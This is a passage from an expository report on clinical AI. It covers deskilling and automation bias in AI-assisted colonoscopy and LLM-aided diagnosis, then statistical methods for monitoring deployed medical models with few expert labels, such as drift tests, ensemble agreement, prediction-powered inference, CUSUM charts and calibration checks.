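Across 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Detection of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. The endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique finds the cancer figures somewhat reassuring, since large growths are easier to see. However, there were too few cancers to reveal a modest change.

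### Other explanations for the fall

Several critics of the study point to workload. Diagnostic colonoscopies at the four centres rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and Venet Osmani, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that tighter schedules or tiredness could have lowered detection. This argument is weakened because the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with spare capacity for diagnostic examinations.

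The suspension raises a different problem, because the centres filled the gap with patients from the waiting list, who may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Budzyń and colleagues list this change as a possible confounder. On the general concern that the two groups differed, they note that the second included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But the second group was also slightly younger, and the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

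Simple deskilling does not easily explain the detection rate on days when the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the only change had been a loss of vigilance when the software was off, detection with it on should have been well above the original 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Perhaps the endoscopists had become less thorough even with the AI running, or perhaps the second group of patients had fewer adenomas. The study had no data from similar centres without AI over the same months, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

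Budzyń and colleagues use the same figures to question earlier trials. If using AI lowers doctors' detection on days without it, the control groups in those trials may have found fewer adenomas than they otherwise would have, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this hard to support without checking whether, in each trial, the doctors in the control group had used AI at all. She also objects that the Polish study did not report withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Doctors who hurried would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

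Osmani doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short interval because the endoscopists' underlying ability was unlikely to change in that time for unrelated reasons. Both points are reasonable, and together they make a change in attention or habit more plausible than a true loss of ability.

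Siddique also concludes that the best performers slipped most. Rates did fall furthest at the two centres where they were initially highest (29.4% and 39.7%). The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues caution that the larger falls at the centres with high rates could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good quarter by chance tends to have a more ordinary one next. This undermines the claim about top performers, but it doesn't explain the overall fall, because nobody chose the four centres for having had a good quarter.

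In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software watches for polyps, doctors can focus less on that and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, which is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills needed when the software fails. This is plausible, but if doctors had shifted their attention to something more useful, detection should have been better on days when the AI was on, and the Polish figures show no such improvement.

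Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to this and other letters, and ask for trials with proper control conditions. That description is fair, because the study had no randomisation between the two periods it compares.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This is a rougher indicator than adenoma detection because it relies on the endoscopist's estimate of size and does not require laboratory confirmation.

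| Polyps of 5 mm or more found | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no deskilling and no lasting improvement. The inexperienced endoscopists' apparent gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist performed each examination. For the experienced group, the odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland.

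The two studies also differed in timing, since Pedersen and colleagues studied doctors after the AI was removed, while Budzyń and colleagues studied days without AI during a period when doctors still used it on other days. Both sets of results would fit a lapse that occurs only while the tool is still in use and disappears once doctors know it is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software, since it didn't raise their detection rate, so removing it would not have affected them. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because their last phase came well over a year after the first.

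*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) reports on a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived continued to improve in those rooms, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 53 endoscopists and was not randomised (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

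More worryingly, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) reports from the same data that doctors detected 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, which would be automation bias by omission rather than deskilling.

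In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team argue that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough for anyone to see without software. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. Their reply gives the cancer rates as 1.8% and 0.7%, but with 2,356 patients in each group, 31 cancers would be 1.3%. The gap is therefore smaller than the published percentages suggest, but still large enough to be worth checking at other centres.

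One observational study from Poland found a decline, but the studies from Norway and Japan did not. Together they are weak evidence of lasting deskilling in colonoscopy, though they give reasonable grounds to suspect a temporary lapse. They have little bearing on radiologists or on doctors who sign AI-drafted notes. Scientific American reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but these figures don't measure whether skills declined.

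### Nudges and warnings

Researchers have also tried to make clinicians more sceptical when the model's advice is likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI use worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also got a two-part nudge. They were shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

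In the randomised comparison, the doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, but the true effect could be very small. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so we can't tell which one worked.

The coloured light prompts the doctor to think, but it also passes on three other models' assessment, so its value depends on those models detecting the mistake. Planted errors may be easier for them to detect than a language model's own errors, which other models trained on similar text could also make. If all three missed an error, the doctor would see a green light beside the wrong recommendation and might check it less than she would without the light. Doctors may also come to ignore the light after months of seeing it, which a session of six cases can't test.

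Explanations, another common proposal, are a doubtful safeguard. Many explanation methods only approximate how the model reached its prediction, after the fact, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output. A persuasive explanation can raise a clinician's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Forming an opinion first

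A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the model's output can't anchor on that output. Sánchez recommends this order as part of what he calls calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms hypotheses, then consults the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. He presents it as a conceptual framework and doesn't estimate its effect on accuracy.

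The order also gives the hospital an independent judgement on each case, if the software stores the first answer. The hospital can then see how often the clinician and the model disagreed, and how often the clinician then switched to the model's answer. In the override example, it would have seen disagreements rise as the model got worse, even while the number of overrides fell. It can also use the first answers as expert labels in later evaluations.

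Independent checking takes time, and saving time is often the reason for buying the software. A radiologist who must read every scan fully before seeing the AI's marks has no less work to do, and under pressure she may enter a hasty answer just to see the marks. The method also doesn't suit live procedures such as colonoscopy, where the marks appear as the camera moves.

Doctors can also anchor on their own first opinion. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, and access to the model made almost no difference to their scores. One explanation, which the researchers proposed but did not test, is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If so, asking doctors to commit to an opinion before seeing the model's could protect them from bad advice but also make good advice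 less useful.

### Practising without the AI

To counter deskilling, experts usually propose that clinicians regularly work with the system off, though these proposals are recommendations rather than study results. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods without AI, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Siddique also suggests that experienced endoscopists practice with the AI off.

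The colonoscopy studies give little reason to think that doctors can keep their skills just by doing some examinations without AI. In the second Polish period, doctors performed 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without AI, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, and their unaided detection was still lower than before. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI, unaided detection did not decline. If the Polish decline was real, working without AI about half the time was not enough to prevent it. Practice might also need feedback, such as a second look by a colleague that shows the doctor what she missed.

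Separate audits are sensible, but they take a long time to measure one doctor's performance. A hospital needs roughly 310 examinations to estimate a doctor's detection rate to within five percentage points if the true rate is about 28%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 examinations on AI-off days in three months, so at that pace the audit would take more than two years. A department can get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but the pooled figure can hide a sharp fall in one doctor's performance.

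Heavy use of AI also leaves fewer unaided examinations to audit. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system, about three-quarters said they used the AI software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies (AGA, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). Hospitals that want to know whether their staff can manage without AI would benefit from measuring unaided performance before introducing it, because that baseline is easy to collect then and can't be recovered afterwards.

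### When human checking makes the result worse

All these remedies assume that a more independent clinician makes care safer, which may not be true when the model is much more accurate than the clinician, because her corrections can then do more harm than good. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% on the same six cases, so submitting its answers unchanged would have scored better than letting the doctors use them.

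The quantities from the override example show when this happens. A check reduces the total number of errors only if clinicians correct more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones:

e·c > (1 − e)·w

Suppose clinicians correct 60% of the model's errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct outputs. (The numbers are invented.)

| Per 10,000 cases | Model errs in 5% | Model errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|
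| Errors corrected | 300 | 60 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 285 | 297 |
| Change in total errors | 15 fewer | 237 more |

The same clinicians, working in the same way, slightly improve the weaker model's results but worsen the stronger one's. At these rates, they break even when the model is wrong about 4.8% of the time. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16.5% of correct ones, so they would break even only if the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. Even that assumes they would replace every wrong recommendation they rejected with the right answer.

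This calculation counts all errors equally, but in medicine some errors do more harm than others. If missing a case of sepsis does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test, a check that prevents one missed case but leads to five extra tests is worthwhile. A clinician may also have information that the model wasn't given. GPT-4 answered written cases in which somebody had already gathered and selected the facts, whereas a doctor on a ward can see that the patient looks worse than the chart suggests.

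There is strong evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together when the task is narrow. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, were no more common with AI support. The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it, but it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI because there was no group in which the AI decided alone.

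Some systems already work without a specialist's check. Sánchez cites one for diabetic retinopathy that achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in 900 people, with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. Whether a specialist would have improved those figures again depends on how many of the system's errors they would have corrected and how many of its correct answers they would have changed to wrong ones. Sánchez's account of the trial doesn't include that comparison.

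Sánchez hypothesizes that checking may work better in tasks where the software's output is easier to verify. A radiologist can look at a spot that software has marked on a mammogram and judge it quickly. Properly checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis without help, so a doctor without time for that has to accept or reject the advice largely on how it sounds.

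There is therefore reason to concentrate clinicians' attention on cases where they are likely to improve the result, such as patients unlike those in the validation data, findings that are quick to verify, and decisions that depend on information the model doesn't have. For the remaining cases, a careful, independent reading of a sample may achieve more than a hurried look at every output. Reading a sample doesn't correct errors in the other cases, but it can show how often the model is wrong.

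A hospital has to keep that figure current before it removes a routine check. In the example, the check was harmful when the model erred in 1% of cases and mildly useful when it erred in 5%. A new scanner or a software update could move a model from one error rate to the other. Clinicians who review every case might also notice a sudden, obvious failure, even if their corrections do slight harm on ordinary days. If the hospital ends that review, it needs another way to detect such a failure quickly.

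## Detecting deterioration with few expert labels

Monitoring methods range from those that need no expert labels to those that need thousands. Comparing this month's data with last year's needs no labels and takes little effort, but it can only show that the data have changed. Measuring accuracy requires labels, so much of the statistical work focuses on estimating accuracy from a small number of them.

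### Comparing inputs and outputs

An input monitor compares recent cases with a reference set, usually from the validation period. For a single blood test, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible result x, it finds the share of patients at or below x in each period, and it keeps the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a test result's distribution in two periods using D, the largest difference between the periods in the share of patients at or below any given value. If 60% of patients used to have a result of 200 or less and 50% do now, D is at least 0.10. With n patients in each period, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which gives a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. This limit is 0.136 for 200 patients, 0.086 for 500 and 0.014 for 20,000. A clinic with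 200 recent patients could therefore easily miss the change in this example, while a large hospital would get alarms about differences far too small to affect anyone's care.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists alternative tests. The Anderson–Darling test is better at finding changes among extreme values. Maximum mean discrepancy compares many inputs at once, which suits images and whole patient records, but its result depends on the formula chosen to measure how similar two cases are. Tests of this kind can have little power to detect a real change when there are very many inputs.

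The same tests work on a model's outputs, such as its risk scores or the share of patients it flags. Guan and colleagues also suggest tracking the model's confidence in its predictions. An output monitor does not raise an alarm when there are changes in inputs that the model barely uses, such as LDH at Clalit. Neither input nor output monitors can detect a change in how inputs relate to patient outcomes, because that change appears only in the outcomes.

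### A decline that input monitors missed

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a decline of this kind. They built a simulator from a survey of technology workers' mental health and trained a model to predict which respondents had sought treatment. The model relied heavily on whether respondents said their mental health interfered with their work. Over 20 steps, the researchers halved the strength of the link between that answer and seeking treatment, as might happen if more people turned to self-help. The distribution of inputs stayed the same.

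The model's precision, another name for positive predictive value, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, with a low of 0.64 on the way. Three input monitors ran throughout:

- Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's three most important inputs never found a significant change.
- A check on whether new records still fitted the overall pattern of the old ones never raised an alarm.
- A measure of divergence across all 22 inputs raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points tested, but with no relation to the decline. It went off when precision was at its highest (0.80) and was silent at two points where precision was below 0.70.

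The researchers deliberately left the inputs unchanged, so the input monitors could not be expected to detect the deterioration. The simulation therefore doesn't show how often such monitors fail in hospitals, and the model was not a clinical tool. But it clearly shows that a lack of alerts from input monitors is not evidence that accuracy is steady.

Lafrance and colleagues propose running such simulations before launch to find a model's weak points. In theirs, precision fell below 0.70 once the link had weakened by about 35% (95% confidence interval 21% to 44%). Weakening the links of four other important inputs by up to half did not push precision below 0.70. If the simulator reflects the real causes reasonably well, a hospital with few labels could use this result to decide which link to check first.

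### Agreement among several models

Another way to monitor without labelling new cases is to run several models and check whether they agree. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this for an FDA-cleared tool that detects bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. For their Ensemble Monitoring Model, they trained five image-reading networks with different designs on 18,370 labelled scans from a public dataset. Each network classifies a scan as "bleed" or "no bleed", and the share of the five that agree with the commercial tool serves as a confidence signal for the radiologist. The method doesn't require access to the tool's internal workings.

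| Tool's answer | More confidence | Same confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five agree | Three or four agree | Two or fewer agree |
| No bleed | All five agree | One to four agree | None agree |

The team tested the system on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| Tool's answer | All five agree | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed, correct | 632 | 151 |
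| Bleed, wrong | 21 | 39 |
| No bleed, correct | 847 | 697 |
| No bleed, wrong | 117 | 415 |

These counts imply that the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of only 60% on this test set. All five networks gave the same wrong answer as the tool in 138 of its 592 errors (23%). Most of those scans had very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, such as calcification.

Fang and colleagues assess the warnings by comparing two percentages. When 5% of scans contain a bleed, for example, warnings about "bleed" answers raise accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. This comparison is misleading because the gain appears to be relative to the accuracy of "bleed" answers, while the false alarms appear to be a share of all scans. Per 1,000 scans, the published rates come to roughly the following.

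| Scans with a bleed | False bleeds corrected | Needless reviews of "bleed" | Missed bleeds found | Needless reviews of "no bleed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "no bleed" answers are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence, because at lower prevalence the false-alarm rate is close to or above the gain in accuracy. But their measure counts all errors equally. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would recheck 18 scans and find four missed bleeds, which many hospitals would consider a good use of time. The calculation also optimistically assumes that radiologists correct every error in the scans they recheck.

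The reassurance of full agreement may be riskier than the warnings. At 5% prevalence, about 2.2% of all "no bleed" answers would be wrong, compared with 0.9% of those on which all five networks agree. But a radiologist who looked less carefully when all five agreed would be doing so for the bleeds that are hardest to see. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this danger of false confidence.

The method needs no labels for new cases, but training its networks takes thousands of labels for each task. The original paper reports that performance levelled off at around 10,000 scans. The team's policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), puts that point at roughly a quarter of the dataset (about 4,600 scans) and also reports that performance differed by sex, age and race.

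The team suggests tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but tested only individual scans. If a new scanner caused the tool and the networks to make the same errors, agreement could stay high while both got worse.

### Correcting machine labels with a few expert ones

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of 10,000 AI scribe notes leave out something important. A second program, perhaps another language model, can grade all of them, but it makes mistakes. Clinicians can read only 200. Prediction-powered inference takes the program's average grade over all the notes and corrects it by the program's average error on the 200 that clinicians read.

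θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)]

Here f(X) is the program's label for a note (1 if faulty, 0 if not) and Y is the clinician's. The first sum runs over all N notes and the second over the n notes that clinicians read, which must be a random sample.

Say the program marks 12% of the 10,000 notes as faulty. In the sample of 200, it marks 26 and the clinicians mark 32. They agree on 23 faulty notes, the clinicians find nine that the program passed, and the program marks three that the clinicians accept. The correction is (32 − 26)/200, or three percentage points, so the estimate is 15%. (The numbers are invented.)

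The combined estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. Using only the clinicians' 200 verdicts, the hospital would estimate 16%, with a margin of 5.1 points, and would need about 440 verdicts to get the same precision. The combined estimate is more precise because the program and the clinicians disagree on only 12 notes, so the correction doesn't vary much from one sample to another.

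If the program is poor, the correction could vary more than the clinicians' verdicts, making the combined estimate worse than one based on those verdicts alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the program's verdicts by a factor that depends on how useful they are and is near zero for a useless program. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) credits both the original method and PPI++ to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023).

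The correction is valid only for the period and patients the sample represents. A hospital that measured it in March can't apply it to notes from June, because the scribe or the grading program may have changed. Any errors clinicians make also remain in the estimate. The method helps less with rare misses, because a random sample of 200 scans contains only about ten bleeds at 5% prevalence.

### Choosing which cases to label

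Clinicians' time goes further if they read more of the cases on which the program is likely to be wrong. In active sampling, each case has its own probability π of expert review, and each correction counts 1/π times:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))]

Here ξ is 1 if a clinician reads the case and 0 otherwise. A reviewed case that had a one-in-ten chance of being selected counts ten times. The best review probability π is proportional to the typical size of the program's error, measured as the square root of its average squared error.

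Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 notes are routine, with the program wrong on 1% of them, and 2,000 are complicated, with the program wrong on 25%. The square roots of these error rates are 0.1 and 0.5, so a complicated note should have five times the chance of review. Clinicians reading 200 notes would review about 89 routine ones and 111 complicated ones. The margin of error would be about 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 for a simple random sample. The hospital must know beforehand which notes are difficult, which it usually has to learn from an earlier set of labelled cases.

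Brawand and colleagues extend the method to hospitals with several grading programs of different cost and accuracy. For each case, their procedure chooses which programs to run and whether to ask an expert. They compared it with active sampling that uses a single program, on three healthcare datasets:

- For summaries of admission laboratory results written by a language model, the confidence interval was about 10% narrower at the budget where the two single-program methods performed equally well.
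- For the prevalence of an underactive thyroid, it was up to 40% narrower at the smallest budget and about 20% narrower at the largest.
- For claims taken from written accounts of hospital stays, it was about 15% narrower at small budgets and no narrower at large ones.

Narrowing an interval by 10% would otherwise take about 23% more expert labels, and narrowing it by 40% would take almost three times as many. However, the comparison was with another active method, so these figures don't show the gain over simple random sampling. They also don't count the fully labelled cases that the procedure needs at the start. All three datasets were fixed, so the study did not test monitoring over time.

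Brawand and colleagues warn that drift can invalidate the estimates of the programs' uncertainty. Their proof implies that the final estimate stays correct on average as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of review, so drift would mainly make it less precise. But if the uncertainty estimates are poor for one group of patients, clinicians may read too few of their cases to notice a problem in that group.

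### A running total of errors

The methods so far estimate a rate at one time. To detect a change as it happens, a hospital can label a small batch of cases every week and keep a control chart. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which Feng and colleagues adapted for feedback loops, follows this rule:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, and k is an allowance set between the normal number and a worrying one. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit. A week with fewer than k errors lowers S, but never below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later rise in errors.

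Suppose clinicians check 50 AI-drafted notes a week and normally find two with serious errors. The hospital wants to know if the rate doubles, so it sets k = 3. In this invented series, the rate doubles in week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (x) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| x − k | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

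No single week is alarming, since about one week in 20 has five or more errors even at the normal rate. The chart raises an alarm in week 6 with a limit of 3 and in week 8 with a limit of 6. The lower limit also produces more false alarms. The averages below assume that errors are independent and that the chart starts from zero.

| Rule for an alarm | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling |
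|---|---|---|
| Six or more errors in one week | 69 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 3 | 41 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 98 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 6 | about 500 weeks | 6.2 weeks |

The CUSUM chart with a limit of 4 gives fewer false alarms and detects deterioration sooner than the single-week rule, because it uses information from several weeks. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms further but delay detection. To improve both, the hospital has to label more notes.

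Errors can also rise because patients have become more complicated. A risk-adjusted chart subtracts the number of errors expected for each week's patients instead of a fixed allowance. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose such charts for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. They cite a study that applied a related method, the sequential probability ratio test, to past deaths in two British scandals. One was at a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, and the other involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered patients.

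### Designing an expert review sample

A chart of errors doesn't give a hospital the tool's sensitivity, which depends only on patients who have the disease. To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within six percentage points, the number of diseased patients needed is:

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.06² ≈ 96

With 100 patients who have the disease, the margin of error is 5.9 percentage points. If 5% of patients have the disease, experts must read about 2,000 random cases to find those 100. At five minutes per case, that takes about 167 hours. Halving the margin would require four times as many cases.

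Some of the sample must come from unflagged cases, because the tool's misses are all among them. These misses are rare, but the hospital can find more of them by oversampling unflagged patients at high risk, such as those who scored just below the threshold. It must then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose a tool reads 10,000 scans, of which 500 show a bleed, and experts review 1,500 of them. (The numbers are invented.)

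| Group | Scans | Reviewed | Weight | Bleeds found | Estimated bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| Unflagged, high risk | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Unflagged, other | 8,000 | 800 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Each reviewed scan's weight is the number of scans in its group divided by the number reviewed in that group. The estimated sensitivity is 450/500, or 90%. Without weights it would be 90/111, or 81%, because the experts deliberately focused on groups where misses were common. If they had skipped the last group, the estimate would be 450/490, or 92%.

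The design gives a margin of about five points with 1,500 readings, whereas a simple random sample would need about 2,800. But each scan read in the last group represents ten, so the estimate would have dropped to 88% if the experts had found two missed bleeds there. The hospital can reduce this sensitivity to chance only by reading more of the ordinary unflagged cases.

Weighting also requires knowing each case's chance of selection. Some radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues saved doubtful cases to a shared folder. Those cases help show how a tool fails, but they can't be weighted to estimate an error rate because nobody knows how many similar cases radiologists left out. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing targeted high-risk samples separately from random ones. They also recommend reviewing a random sample of cases on which the AI judge and the clinician agree, since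 both may have made the same mistake.

Reviewers should not know the model's output, because a reading made with that output in view can't test the model. Mixing the groups also helps, because a radiologist who knows that a scan comes from the high-risk group may examine it more closely than usual.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest testing AI judges on both fresh cases and a fixed set that experts have already labelled. The method works equally well for an AI scribe or any other hosted model. If the results on the fixed set change, the software has changed. If they stay the same while the results on fresh cases get worse, the likely cause is a change in the patients or in how clinicians use the system.

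### Tracking calibration

Checking calibration requires many outcomes, but for most risk scores these come from the medical record, so experts don't have to label each case. The simplest check divides the number of observed events by the number the model predicted. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 10% and 130 of them have the event, the ratio is 130/100, or 1.3. Chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 81 or more than 119 events, so this ratio should raise an alarm.

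The overall ratio can be 1 simply because errors cancel out, for instance if the model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones. The hospital should therefore repeat the check within bands of predicted risk, but each band contains fewer patients. If 50 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, the model predicts 20 events, and anything from 14 to 26 is compatible with good calibration. Measuring the event rate in that band to within five percentage points takes about 370 patients, and ten bands can require several thousand. Treatment that prevents some of the predicted events also lowers the ratio, even if the model has not deteriorated.

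### When outcomes arrive late

Lafrance and colleagues used their simulation to measure the effect of late outcomes. They assumed 300 predictions a day, so the whole decline took about 33 days. They set an alarm to go off when precision fell by more than five percentage points.

| Delay in outcomes | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Day 10 |
| One week | Day 17 |
| One month | None during the simulation |
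| One year | None during the simulation |

The last two results reflect the length of the simulation more than the alarm's performance. With a month's delay, the newest outcomes available on day 33 came from the first few days, before precision had fallen. Had the simulation continued, the alarm would have gone off around day 40 with a month's delay and around day 375 with a year's. The delay adds its own length to the detection time, so at 300 predictions a day, a month's delay means about 9,000 more predictions from a model that has already declined.

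The alarm was also unsteady. Even with immediate outcomes, it sounded on day 10, stopped for the next three steps and then sounded continuously from day 17. Each estimate of precision came from about 270 flagged people, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is as large as the fall the alarm was meant to detect.

For some models, a hospital can detect deterioration sooner by checking early outcomes. Clalit's model predicts admissions over a year, but Clalit could compare admissions in the first three months of that year with those in the first three months after the original validation. This would reveal many declines nine months earlier, but would miss a change that affects only later admissions.

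### False alarms and late detection

In a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They limit the argument to predictive models, excluding generative ones.

As evidence of the need, Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after launch. The source of the figure is unclear. Dolin and colleagues credit it to "a recent review", while Brawand and colleagues give it in almost the same words and cite Wu and colleagues' *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2021. If that paper is the source, the figure is more than five years old and can't describe the 1,357 devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. But a 2021 paper was no longer very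 recent in 2025, when Dolin and colleagues were writing, so Brawand and colleagues' citation may be wrong. The figure also covers only plans that come with a device, so it doesn't show how many hospitals do their own monitoring.

The case for formal tests doesn't depend on that figure. Guan and colleagues describe the simple alternative, which is to raise an alarm when measured performance falls below the validation result by more than a fixed amount. This rule ignores chance. Dolin and colleagues would test whether the true fall exceeds an acceptable limit τ:

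H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is performance at launch and M₁ is performance now. The test raises an alarm only if the data would be unlikely under H₀. Choosing τ is a clinical decision about how large a decline matters to patients.

Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 90% at launch, the hospital accepts a fall of five points, and experts have identified 100 recent patients with the disease. If the true sensitivity is now exactly 85%, a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever measured sensitivity is below 85% will raise a false alarm more than 40% of the time. A formal test at the 5% level raises an alarm only if the tool detected 78 or fewer of the 100 patients, which happens about 4% of the time. But if the true sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the formal test misses the decline about two times in three.

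With few labels, a formal test that limits false alarms will miss real declines or find them late. The usual 5% significance level is a convention, and a hospital can reasonably accept more false alarms if a missed decline could kill patients and the first response to an alarm is just to read another hundred cases. For a tool that predicts missed appointments, the hospital might prefer to wait for more evidence.

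False alarms also become more likely as a hospital runs more tests. If it tests 22 independent inputs at the 5% level, it has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm each time it runs the set. It could divide the 5% among the 22 tests, but each test would then require stronger evidence and take longer to detect a real change. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, while a hospital keeps testing new data.

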